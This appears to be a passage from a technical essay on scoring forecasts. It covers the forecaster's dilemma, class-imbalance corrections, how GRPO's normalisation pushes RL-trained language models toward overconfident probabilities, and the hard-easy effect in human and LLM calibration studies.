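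Lehmann found that 35 of 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions had deadlines still in the future. They were only 1.7% of the set, but including them raised the measured frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points for the same forecasts. Keeping only questions whose scheduled date has passed fixes this. A model trained on all resolved questions would learn that events happen sooner and more often than they do.

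### Judging forecasters on disasters

The public tends to check forecasts only after a disaster. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter, and the country's supreme court finally cleared them in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses this case to introduce the problem in its title. If people check forecasts only when a disaster follows, w₀ is zero, and the formula gives a best report of 100% for any disaster that is possible.

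The same thing happens with forecasts of quantities. If the weight depends on the outcome, the best forecast distribution is the true one multiplied by the weight and rescaled to add up to 1. Lerch and colleagues showed this in a simulation where each outcome was the sum of a signal and some noise. The outcomes had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the signal accounted for a third of the variance. One forecaster knew the signal and reported the correct distribution. A second ignored the signal and always reported the overall distribution of outcomes. A third, the "extremist", knew the signal but added 2.5 to every forecast. The table gives their average CRPS, where lower is better.

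| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the signal | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Ignores the signal | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest outcomes. Those outcomes average about 2.1, partly because the signal was high but mostly because of high noise, which nobody could have predicted. The honest forecasts for these cases average 0.7, while the extremist's average 3.2, which is slightly closer. The effect depends on outcomes being hard to predict. When the signal explained most of the variation, the honest forecaster did better on the extremes too.

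Lerch and colleagues found a similar reversal in forecasts of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. A model whose parameters could change over time beat a simpler one with fixed parameters, with a CRPS of 0.292 against 0.330 one quarter ahead. In quarters with growth below 0.1%, the simpler model did better, with 0.654 against 0.659. That gap is tiny and is based on about a tenth of the quarters, but the simpler model had a clearer lead on the same quarters under the log score.

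An evaluator can safely group cases by forecast, but not by outcome. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains this with supermarket sales. The forecast for an item that sold nothing today must have been too high, because nobody forecasts negative sales. A manager who looks only at unsold items will therefore always find the forecasts too high, and one who looks only at bestsellers will usually find them too low. To find a real bias, the manager should take all the items with a forecast of about ten sales and check whether they sold ten on average.

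The dilemma has affected recent comparisons between AI and physics-based weather models. Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded that physics-based models are better at predicting record heat, cold and wind. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied several scores to the same 2022 forecasts from three AI models and the European weather centre's main physics-based model. When they scored only the records that occurred, the physics-based model generally won. When they used a threshold-weighted squared error, which also counts false alarms, it did worse than all three AI models at longer lead times.

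Their counts for record heat explain the reversal. The physics-based model predicted 1.5 times as many records as occurred. It missed 47% of the real ones, and 65% of the records it predicted were false alarms. Aurora, one of the AI models, predicted only 0.4 times as many records as occurred. It missed 73% of the real ones, but only 29% of its predicted records were false alarms. Scoring only the records that occurred leaves out false alarms, the physics-based model's main weakness. Biegert and colleagues also found that the models were about equally good at identifying when records were more likely, and differed mainly in calibration.

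The AI models in that comparison each gave a single number, and developers usually train such models to minimise average error, which pulls the forecasts towards the middle. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, avoided this problem by comparing forecasts that gave probabilities. For record heat three days ahead, two AI models had Brier scores 21% and 24% better than the European centre's physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. The advantage depended on which record of the weather was used to score the forecasts. It was 7% and 10% with readings from 5,778 weather stations, and with an older reconstruction of the weather, the physics-based ensemble sometimes scored better.

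### Rebalancing rare cases

Machine-learning developers often apply the tilt on purpose. If only 1% of patients have a disease, a classifier that labels every patient healthy is 99% accurate but detects no cases. Developers commonly rebalance the training data until half the cases are positive, by duplicating positive cases (oversampling) or discarding negative ones (undersampling). A third method, SMOTE, creates artificial positive cases by interpolating between real ones.

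All three methods make positives count more than negatives. With 1% positives, balancing the classes multiplies the odds by 99, so a patient with a true risk of 1% gets a forecast of 50%, and one with a true risk of 5% gets 84%.

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured the damage in logistic regression, a standard model for estimating probabilities. They calculated how far the log-odds of the forecasts would have to move, on average, to be right. The last column of the table gives the correction the tilt formula predicts.

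| Share of positives | Median correction measured | Correction predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.5 or lower | −4.6 |
| 10% | −2.1 or lower | −2.2 |
| 30% | −0.7 or lower | −0.8 |

Without rebalancing, the medians were between −0.05 and 0.03. For real data from women with ovarian tumours, about 20% of which were malignant, the formula predicts a correction of −1.44, close to the measured values of −1.32 to −1.50 for the rebalanced models.

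Rebalancing did not improve how well the models separated patients with the disease from those without it. Undersampling often made the separation worse because it throws data away. If 1% of 2,500 patients have the disease, undersampling leaves about 25 patients with it and 25 without.

A simple repair is to re-estimate the model's intercept, a constant added to every patient's log-odds, on the original data. When van den Goorbergh and colleagues did this, nearly all the median corrections returned to between −0.07 and 0.03. But SMOTE in particular also made the forecasts too extreme, and moving them all by the same amount can't correct that.

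Changing the cut-off for action is usually better than rebalancing. In the tumour data, the unbalanced model caught only 31% of cancers with a cut-off of 50% risk. Lowering the cut-off to 19%, the share of cancers in the training data, gave about the same results as rebalancing, and both caught roughly 70% to 75% of cancers. This is because, by the formula, balancing the classes turns a risk of 19% into a forecast of 50%. But the unbalanced model still gives undistorted probabilities, so doctors and patients with different priorities can use different cut-offs.

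These experiments tested only logistic regression. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a paper on deaths after heart surgery, cites later work by Welvaars and colleagues in which resampling often made other kinds of model over-predict events too. Large neural networks may respond differently, since the effect of weights can fade with long training. Some methods of training language models by reward also apply this tilt, as a later section explains.

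### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

An organiser can emphasise extremes without rewarding exaggeration by putting the weight on questions instead of outcomes. In the CRPS, each temperature threshold is one such question, and the threshold-weighted CRPS gives each threshold z a weight w(z), fixed in advance:

∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if it was and 0 otherwise. To focus on heat above 35 degrees, the organiser sets w(z) to 1 above 35 and 0 below. The weights don't depend on the day's temperature, so the honest forecast is still optimal. If the day turns out cool, a forecaster who gave a high chance of 40 degrees is still penalised for the false alarm. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, this weighting returned the extremist to last place (last column of the table).

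For a yes-or-no question, which has no range of outcomes to divide up, the organiser can choose a proper rule that puts more weight on the probabilities at which people make decisions, as Buja and colleagues recommend. If missing a disaster is ten times as bad as a false alarm, people should act when the risk exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. They can apply that threshold to honest forecasts, so a forecaster who believes the risk is 2% doesn't have to report 17%.

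Another approach still scores the forecast mainly when an extreme occurs, but changes the score to remove the incentive to exaggerate. *Weighted scoringRules* (Allen, 2023) describes two versions based on the log score. The conditional likelihood score counts only extreme outcomes and measures how well the forecast predicted their size, given that an extreme happened. Exaggerating the chance of an extreme doesn't improve this score, but a forecaster who gave it 1% can get the same score as one who gave it 50%. The censored likelihood score fixes this by also scoring the probability of an extreme on days when none occurs.

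Many of these scores have the drawback of being proper but not strictly proper. If all the weight is above 35 degrees, two forecasts that agree above 35 get the same threshold-weighted CRPS, however much they differ below it. Giving lower temperatures a small positive weight solves this.

The threshold-weighted squared error that Biegert and colleagues used also penalises false alarms more than misses of the same size. If the forecast is 2 degrees below the threshold and the outcome is 2 degrees above, the penalty is 4. If the forecast is 2 degrees above and the outcome is 2 degrees below, the penalty is 12. Honest forecasts of the average are still optimal, but among imperfect forecasters the score favours cautious ones, so it suits people poorly if they worry more about missed disasters than about false alarms. The physics-based model's bad result under this score is therefore weaker evidence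 against it than it seems.

Weighted scores can also be worse at telling good forecasters from bad ones, because they ignore much of the data. In the simulation, knowing the signal lowered the ordinary CRPS by about a fifth but the threshold-weighted version by only about a twentieth. Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores did not consistently detect the better forecast more often than unweighted ones, even in tests they had designed to favour weighting. Allen still argues for using weighted scores because any difference between forecasts that they detect is easier to interpret.

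With little data, weighted scores can reward forecasters for understating the chance of extremes. If none of the outcomes in a sample reaches the threshold, the forecaster who gave extremes the lowest probability gets the best threshold-weighted score, however likely extremes really were. In one experiment by Lerch and colleagues, with 100 observations per test, raising the threshold made the tests more likely to favour a forecast that understated the chance of extremes. A weighted score therefore needs enough observations beyond the threshold to rank forecasters reliably.

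## How do training algorithms reweight questions?

Developers of language models can unintentionally make a question's weight depend on its outcome, through a step in the training algorithm that looks like routine rescaling. When questions have a known right answer, this step changes how much easy and hard questions count. But when a model forecasts uncertain events, it can teach the model to assign a probability of 99% when the evidence supports 70%.

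### From rewards to updates

Shao and colleagues introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in 2024 to train models in mathematical reasoning, and DeepSeek's R1 models made it popular. It works as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same question, often 8 or 16.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward.
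4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives the attempt's "advantage".
5. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens (words or pieces of words) in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58.

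Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *ALPHABET* that, for forecasting rewards, subtracting the average reward doesn't change the direction of the expected update. It only multiplies the update's size by 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of attempts. With eight attempts, the expected update is seven-eighths as large.

The division in step 4 is the controversial part, and two related methods do not use it. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict the reward and compares each attempt's reward with that prediction. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts.

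### How much easy and hard questions count

Let q be the model's pass rate on a question, the chance that an attempt is right. Rewards of 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)). Without division by the standard deviation, training moves the parameters in the direction that raises the average pass rate fastest. With large groups, the division multiplies each question's contribution to the update by 1/√(q(1 − q)).

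| Pass rate | Weight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 20% or 80% | 2.5 |
| 5% or 95% | 4.6 |
| 1% or 99% | 10.1 |

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "question-level difficulty bias". *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains that the weight is the slope of 2 arcsin √q, so GRPO with large groups optimizes the average of 2 arcsin √q instead of the average pass rate q.

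The two goals can conflict. An update might raise the pass rate on one question from 5% to 6% but lower it on another from 50% to 48%. The average pass rate falls, so training without the division opposes the update. With the division, the gain counts for 0.044 and the loss for 0.040, so training favours it.

Both averages are highest when the model answers every question correctly, so the choice between them matters only if improving on one question makes the model worse on another, or if training stops early. The same is true of the fixed weights discussed earlier.

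A question can have a large weight and still produce a small update. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that very easy and very hard questions get larger advantages than those with a 50% pass rate. That is true of the attempts with the rarer outcome, but not of the group's average. If one attempt in eight is right, it gets an advantage of 2.65, while the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each. The average size of the eight advantages is 0.66, compared with 1 for an evenly split group.

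Bay and Yearick prove that the size of a question's update is the group's standard deviation multiplied by the difference between what its right and wrong attempts would teach. If that difference is the same, a question with a 50% pass rate gets an update 2.3 times as large as a question with a 5% pass rate. Without the division by the standard deviation, it would be 5.3 times as large. GRPO still learns most from questions of middling difficulty, but by a smaller margin.

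Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems with recorded pass rates for the model Llama-3.1-8B, based on 64 attempts at each problem. They counted a problem as extreme if its pass rate was below 10% or above 90%. With very large groups, the division would raise the extreme problems' share of the total update from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

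The rise is smaller because very easy and very hard questions often produce no update. If the attempts at a question are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero. For G attempts at a question with pass rate q, the probability of this is q^G + (1 − q)^G, which is 66% for eight attempts at a 5% pass rate. On Big-Math, 44% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong. A variant of GRPO called DAPO replaces these groups with newly sampled ones. No method that compares attempts within a group can learn from a question that the model never gets right, however large the question's nominal weight.

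### Long and short answers

GRPO also divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens. Liu and colleagues point out that the model therefore learns to keep right answers short but has an incentive to make wrong answers long. A right answer of 100 tokens gets ten times as much encouragement per token as one of 1,000 tokens, and a wrong answer of 100 tokens likewise gets ten times as much discouragement per token.

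*RL in Name Only* (2025) gives the same explanation and adds some evidence that learning from wrong answers makes responses longer. With a simpler training method, models that learned from both right and wrong answers wrote longer responses than models that learned only from right ones.

Liu and colleagues found the same division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's published formula doesn't include it. They suspect it came from the code for pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training. In pretraining, every block of text has the same length, so dividing by length only rescales the whole update. When developers used the code on answers of different lengths, dividing by length implicitly gave those answers different weights.

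Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on maths problems with each method. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward began to improve more slowly. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter, without reducing accuracy. The experiment removed both divisions at once, so it can't show how much each contributed, but the division by length is the obvious cause of the longer answers.

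*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a later comparison of GRPO and Dr. GRPO on seven maths benchmarks. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 39.1% and Dr. GRPO 38.6%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 44.6% and Dr. GRPO 44.7%. The choice between the two seems to matter little for accuracy in maths.

### When the outcome is uncertain

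In forecasting, all attempts at a question are scored against the same outcome. Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance of an event, and three attempts report 60%, 70% and 80%. The reward is the negative Brier score, so higher is better. The last two columns show the advantage averaged over many such events.

| Report | Penalty if Yes | Penalty if No | Advantage without the division | Advantage with the division |
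|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.003 | −0.54 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | +0.007 | +0.11 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.003 | +0.43 |

When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the best of the three reports changes from the honest 70% to 80%. The three penalties are closer together if the event happens (standard deviation 0.049) than if it doesn't (0.114), so the division makes a Yes count 2.3 times as much as a No. By the tilt formula from the previous section, the best possible report is then 84%.

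The tilt also feeds on itself. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the rewards if the event happens and σ₀ the standard deviation if it doesn't. When the attempts are close together around some report m, any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule gives

σ₀/σ₁ ≈ m/(1 − m).

The tilted odds are therefore the honest odds multiplied by the odds of the model's current reports. For a belief of 70% and current reports around 70%, the best report is 84%. Once the reports have moved to 84%, the best report is 93%, then 97%. The reports continue toward certainty unless the honest probability is exactly 50%.

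A proper score normally prevents this by penalizing errors near certainty heavily. At a report of 97%, a No pushes the report down about 32 times as hard as a Yes pushes it up. After the division, the two pushes are about equally strong, so an event with a 70% chance pushes the report up more often than down. GRPO in effect replaces the proper score with something close to the linear rule from the first section, under which the best report is always 0% or 100%.

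### Training on noisy outcomes

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested this with two experiments. The first used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own chance of a Yes, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The model was just a table of adjustable numbers for choosing a forecast from 1% to 99% in each category, and its reward was the log score. Because each category had separate entries in the table, improving the forecasts for one category didn't require worsening them for another.

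In the second experiment, they trained the language model Qwen3-4B on results from a real laboratory study in which biologists reduced the activity of about 2,000 genes, one at a time, in human cells. The model had to give the probability that reducing a particular gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes. The researchers balanced the data so that half the answers were Yes, and tested the model on genes it had not seen in training.

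The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies after grouping similar forecasts. Accuracy is the share of questions where the forecast was on the right side of 50%.

| Method | ECE, artificial | Accuracy, artificial | ECE, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
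| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

On the artificial questions, the model trained with GRPO learned to report 99% for every category with a chance above 50% and 1% for every category below. A forecaster who does this has an expected ECE of 0.24, almost exactly what Bereket and Leskovec measured. Accuracy didn't fall because each forecast was on the same side of 50% as the category's true chance, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

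GRPO also lost information about which events were more likely, since categories with 60% and 95% chances of Yes both got forecasts of 99%. To measure this loss, Bereket and Leskovec calculated the chance that a randomly chosen Yes had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen No. It was 75% with the division and 82% without it on the artificial questions, and 69% with it and 72% without it on the gene questions.

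They also simulated how the bias grows for an event with a 70% chance. When the model's attempts were spread evenly between 1% and 99%, the division caused almost no bias, because by symmetry the rewards vary equally after a Yes and a No. The bias appeared when the attempts gathered around 70%, which happens as the model starts to find the right answer. The division then favoured more extreme reports, and more strongly as the attempts moved higher.

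The gene result probably overstates the harm to a careful developer. GRPO's reward on held-out questions began falling early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec evaluated a late version to see where training led. Someone who kept the version with the best held-out reward would have had a less overconfident model. Division by length can't explain the result, since they removed it from every run.

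### More than two outcomes

Ye and colleagues extended the theory to questions with several possible outcomes. Let q_k be the probability that the evidence supports for outcome k, and σ_k the standard deviation of the model's rewards if k happens. In their Proposition 2, with very large groups, the best report for outcome k is proportional to

q_k / (σ_k + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The honest report remains optimal only if all the σ_k are equal. The proposition assumes that every attempt relies on the same evidence. In practice, their model searches for news articles, and different attempts can find different ones.

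The tilt can also make a forecast less confident. Suppose the honest probabilities for three candidates are 50%, 30% and 20%, and the standard deviation of the rewards is twice as large if the first candidate wins as it is if either of the others wins. Ignoring ε, the best report is 33%, 40% and 27%, which is less confident than the honest forecast and wrongly makes the second candidate the favourite. Ye and colleagues prove that the tilt sharpens a forecast, or at least doesn't flatten it, when likelier outcomes have smaller standard deviations.

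In their experiments, it did produce overconfidence. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a language model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, with forecasts on several dates per event. They rewarded two runs with the Brier score and two with the log score, and used the division in one run of each pair. The table gives Brier scores on 230 later events. These scores add up the squared errors for all the outcomes, so they range from 0 to 2, and an unusable answer gets a 2.

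| Reward in training | With the division | Without the division |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The untrained model scored 0.731 in the paper's main results, so training with the division seems to have been worse than no training. Accuracy did not differ significantly within either pair. The division mostly harmed calibration, and the runs that used it gave forecasts that were too extreme.

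Unusable answers account for part of the gap between the two runs trained with the Brier score. The run with the division produced 121 unusable answers out of 3,188, while the run without it produced 3. Excluding these answers shrinks the gap from 0.090 to about 0.04. In the log-score pair, the run with the division produced 10 and the run without it produced 13, and excluding them leaves the gap at about 0.09. The log-score runs are therefore cleaner evidence that the division distorts probabilities.

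According to Ye and colleagues, Turtel and colleagues' *Outcome-based reinforcement learning to predict the future* (2025) and Chandak and colleagues' OpenForecaster (2025) had already dropped the division. Ye and colleagues retrained GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster's method, again without the division. The model's Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on FutureX, another set of forecasting questions, but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on the Polymarket events.

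That result is weak evidence about the effect of the division, because no matching run kept it. The OpenForecaster method also trains a model to give one answer and a confidence, so Ye and colleagues had to split the remaining probability equally among the other outcomes. The retrained model also made fewer searches and read fewer articles than the untrained one. Dropping the division removes one source of bad forecasts, but the model still has to learn to find and use evidence.

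### Rising confidence on right-or-wrong questions

Models can also become more confident when they train only on questions graded right or wrong and never state a probability. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and measured the typical probability the model gave to each token it wrote. They used the same 100 questions at each level of difficulty throughout, with 20 attempts per question.

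| Difficulty | Before training | After 60 steps | After 240 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Level 3 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Before training, the model gave noticeably lower probabilities to its words on hard questions than on easy ones. After 240 steps that difference had disappeared, and the model gave high probabilities to the words in its wrong attempts as well as its right ones. The probabilities therefore became less useful as a sign of difficulty, even though the difference in accuracy between easy and hard questions had grown.

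This is different from the confidence a model expresses in a forecast. A model can assign high probability to each word it writes and still write that it is only 60% sure, so these measurements don't show whether its stated probabilities also became too high.

The cause is uncertain too. Zhou and colleagues mainly blame clipping, a rule that limits how far an update can move a token's probability. They argue that increases build up until they reach the limit, while decreases soon stop. Bereket and Leskovec found that much tighter clipping did not change calibration in their artificial task, but they measured stated probabilities.

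Some of the rise probably comes from the reward itself. If a model's two candidate answers have a 60% and a 40% chance of being right, always giving the more likely one earns 0.60 on average, while choosing between them in proportion to those chances earns 0.52. Rewarding only correctness therefore encourages the model to commit to one answer, with or without the division.

### The case for dividing

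The division may help with hard questions. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 questions with pass rates drawn from Big-Math. After 150 steps, the average pass rate on the hardest quarter of questions was 99% with the division and 88% without it. But the simulation gave every question its own parameter, so improving on hard questions couldn't lower the pass rate on others, as it can in a language model.

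Zhou and colleagues instead gave the most weight to questions with pass rates near 50%. They kept GRPO's division but multiplied each question's update by 4q(1 − q), which is 1 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.19 at 5%. Between those two pass rates, the combined weight falls from 2 to 0.9, whereas GRPO's own weight rises from 2 to 4.6. The change raised average accuracy on three maths benchmarks from 30.4% to 31.3%, too small a gain to settle which questions deserve more weight.

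A more practical argument for the division is that it makes training steadier. It puts every question's rewards on the same scale, so a developer can combine a task that pays 0 or 1 with one that pays up to 100 without the larger rewards dominating. It also keeps the updates from shrinking as the attempts become more alike. This can be a disadvantage for forecasts, because a group of reports between 70% and 71% then changes the model about as much as a group between 50% and 90%.

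The forecasting experiments provide little evidence that training needs the division to stay stable. Without it, Bereket and Leskovec's gene model reached its best held-out score near the end of training, and Ye and colleagues' models produced at most 13 unusable answers out of 3,188. But each experiment used only one kind of task, with rewards on one scale, so they didn't test the case where the division should help most.

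Developers can often get the common scale another way, by normalising advantages over a whole batch of questions instead of within each one. Liu and colleagues note that this is the usual practice in reinforcement learning. A single divisor for the batch leaves the relative weights of easy and hard questions unchanged. In a large batch, one event's outcome also barely changes the divisor, so a Yes and a No count almost equally and the honest forecast stays very close to optimal. Tasks with large rewards can still dominate a mixed batch, but a developer can counter this by dividing each task's rewards by a constant chosen in advance.

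## What does the mix of easy and hard questions do to confidence?

People tend to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and language models show it too. A test designer can therefore make the same forecaster look overconfident or underconfident by changing the mix of questions. The mix in a model's training data can also affect its later confidence on easier or harder questions.

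### The hard-easy effect in people

In the standard experiment, people answer questions with two options, such as whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population. They then give the probability that they are right, from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certain). Overconfidence is their average confidence minus their share of right answers. In 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported overconfidence on question sets where people got less than about 75% right, and underconfidence on easier sets.

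Many psychologists blamed overconfidence on flaws in thinking, such as remembering mostly the evidence that supports one's own answer. In 1991, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting attributed it instead to how experimenters chose their questions. Suppose someone guesses which of two cities is larger by picking the capital, and this rule works for 80% of pairs. An experimenter who favors tricky pairs, such as Canberra and Sydney, might build a set in which the rule works only 60% of the time. Someone who reports 80% confidence on that set looks 20 points overconfident, although 80% is right for city pairs in general. By the tilt formula, the experimenter has given wrong answers about 2.7 times the weight of right ones.

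In several later studies, overconfidence shrank or vanished when researchers used representative samples of questions. Griffin and Tversky objected in 1992 that these samples were simply easier, and other teams found overconfidence again with harder questions. Juslin, Winman and Olsson responded in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000) by reviewing studies that used two-option questions. They found that representative and hand-picked samples differed in ways that difficulty didn't explain, and that the hard-easy effect almost disappeared when they corrected for two statistical artefacts.

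One artefact comes from the ends of the confidence scale. Suppose people know how likely they are to be right but put an imprecise number on it. Their errors can only lower the number when they are certain and only raise it when they are guessing. In the extreme case, someone who picks numbers at random between 50% and 100% has an average confidence of 75% on every test. That person looks 25 points overconfident after getting half the answers right and 25 points underconfident after getting them all right. The switch from overconfidence to underconfidence comes at 75% correct, as in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's data.

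Luck creates the other artefact, because researchers often use the same answers to measure both a test's difficulty and a person's overconfidence. Suppose someone takes many tests of 50 questions, has a 75% chance of being right on every question, and always reports 75%. Luck alone typically moves their score about 6 points above or below 75%. A score of 69% makes the test look hard and the person look 6 points overconfident, while a score of 81% makes the test look easy and the person look 6 points underconfident.

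Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out when the effect must appear. Let d be the share of right answers on a test and f the average confidence, so that overconfidence is f − d. Then

cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d).

A negative value means that overconfidence tends to be lower on tests with a higher share of right answers, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. The value must be negative if average confidence varies less from test to test than the share of right answers does.

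This condition almost always holds. In Merkle's model, people know the right probability for each question but make random errors when they report it. If those probabilities are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the effect appears whenever the variance of the errors is below 0.167, even if people make no errors. Estimates of this variance from real experiments are only 0.015 to 0.03.

Merkle concludes that the presence of the hard-easy effect alone can't help psychologists choose between theories of confidence. Its size can still be informative if researchers measure difficulty separately. Juslin and colleagues accept that people's confidence may follow difficulty only loosely, even with perfect measurement. But they doubt that a thinking bias is the cause, because a habit of remembering only supporting evidence would have to reverse on easy tests to produce underconfidence.

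A forecaster can also show the effect while making the best possible use of the information it has. The earlier model's cue flags 80% of hard questions and 20% of easy ones. If the model gives the best confidence for each value of the cue, its average confidence is as follows.

| Mix of questions | Confidence on easy questions (95% right) | Confidence on hard questions (55% right) |
|---|---|---|
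| 80% easy, 20% hard | 89% | 79% |
| 20% easy, 80% hard | 71% | 61% |

The model is calibrated both on the questions that look easy to it and on those that look hard, but a researcher who sorts them by true difficulty still finds the hard-easy effect. The error is 24 points on the rarer kind of question and 6 points on the more common kind.

### Language models and life expectancy

A cleaner test needs questions whose difficulty the researcher knows in advance and the forecaster can see. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, LifeEval. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have reached. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For a man who has reached 80, the guess is almost certain to be within 20 years but will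 probably be off by more than 1.

US life tables give the true probability that each guess is close enough, so luck can't affect the score. Difficulty is one minus the probability that the best possible guess is close enough.

Michael and colleagues published their analysis plan in advance and tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025. On the 1-year questions, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their true chance of being right was 9.6%. On the 20-year questions, their confidence was 80.5% and their true chance was 92.0%.

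They also measured how fast overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and a slope of 1 means confidence stays the same however hard the question is. The average slope was 0.168 for the five models marketed as reasoning models and 0.732 for the six chat models. So when the chance of success falls by 10 points, confidence falls by about 8 points for a typical reasoning model and about 3 for a typical chat model. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence barely changed with difficulty.

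Some reasoning models may have remembered the life tables. An AI judge found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from GPT-o3. It found almost none in the answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. But these two models had slopes of only 0.18 and 0.33, while every chat model except Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slope of at least 0.60, so memory can't explain the whole difference between reasoning and chat models.

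Michael and colleagues also used five existing question sets. Across all their tests, the models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%, but the gap varied greatly from set to set. On logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, average confidence was 84% and accuracy was 59%. On reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, the models were slightly less confident, at 82%, but far more accurate, at 94%.

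The LSAT questions were hard for only some of the models. Four models got at least 95% of them right. Three of these had an average confidence within 5 points of their accuracy, and the fourth, GPT-o3, was 15 points underconfident. The other seven models got between 29% and 45% right and were overconfident by 26 to 55 points.

The 75% crossover from the human experiments didn't hold for the models. They answered 82% of true-or-false trivia questions correctly but were still overconfident by 10 points.

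### How errors cancel

Claude Haiku 3 behaved on the LSAT and SAT questions much like the earlier forecaster with one confidence for everything.

| | LSAT (86 questions) | SAT (173 questions) | Average over all 259 | Average of the two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 67.4% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Accuracy | 29.1% | 88.4% | 68.7% | 58.8% |
| Overconfidence (points) | +38.3 | −20.9 | −1.3 | +8.7 |

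The model looks almost perfectly calibrated on average over all the questions, because its 38-point overconfidence on the LSAT cancels a smaller underconfidence on twice as many SAT questions. If the two tests count equally, it looks clearly overconfident. DeepSeek-V3 is 5.0 points underconfident on average over all the questions, but 3.5 points overconfident if the two tests count equally.

The expected calibration error (ECE) ignores the direction of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group of similar forecasts, so overconfidence in one group can't cancel underconfidence in another. But hard and easy questions that receive the same confidence fall into the same group, where their errors can still cancel.

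The cancellation is harder to spot when confidence moves in the wrong direction. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* uses 12,000 factual questions, such as "name one person who received this award between these years". Equal numbers of questions have one, two, four and six right answers. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-70B. Stated confidence is how sure the model said it was when asked after answering. Agreement, which some researchers use as a measure of confidence, is the share of 20 attempts that gave the most common answer.

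| Number of right answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 55.4% | 59.9% | 61.7% | 56.3% |
| Stated confidence | 63.6% | 60.9% | 56.1% | 54.4% | 58.8% |
| Agreement between attempts | 51.3% | 48.9% | 40.2% | 35.9% | 44.1% |

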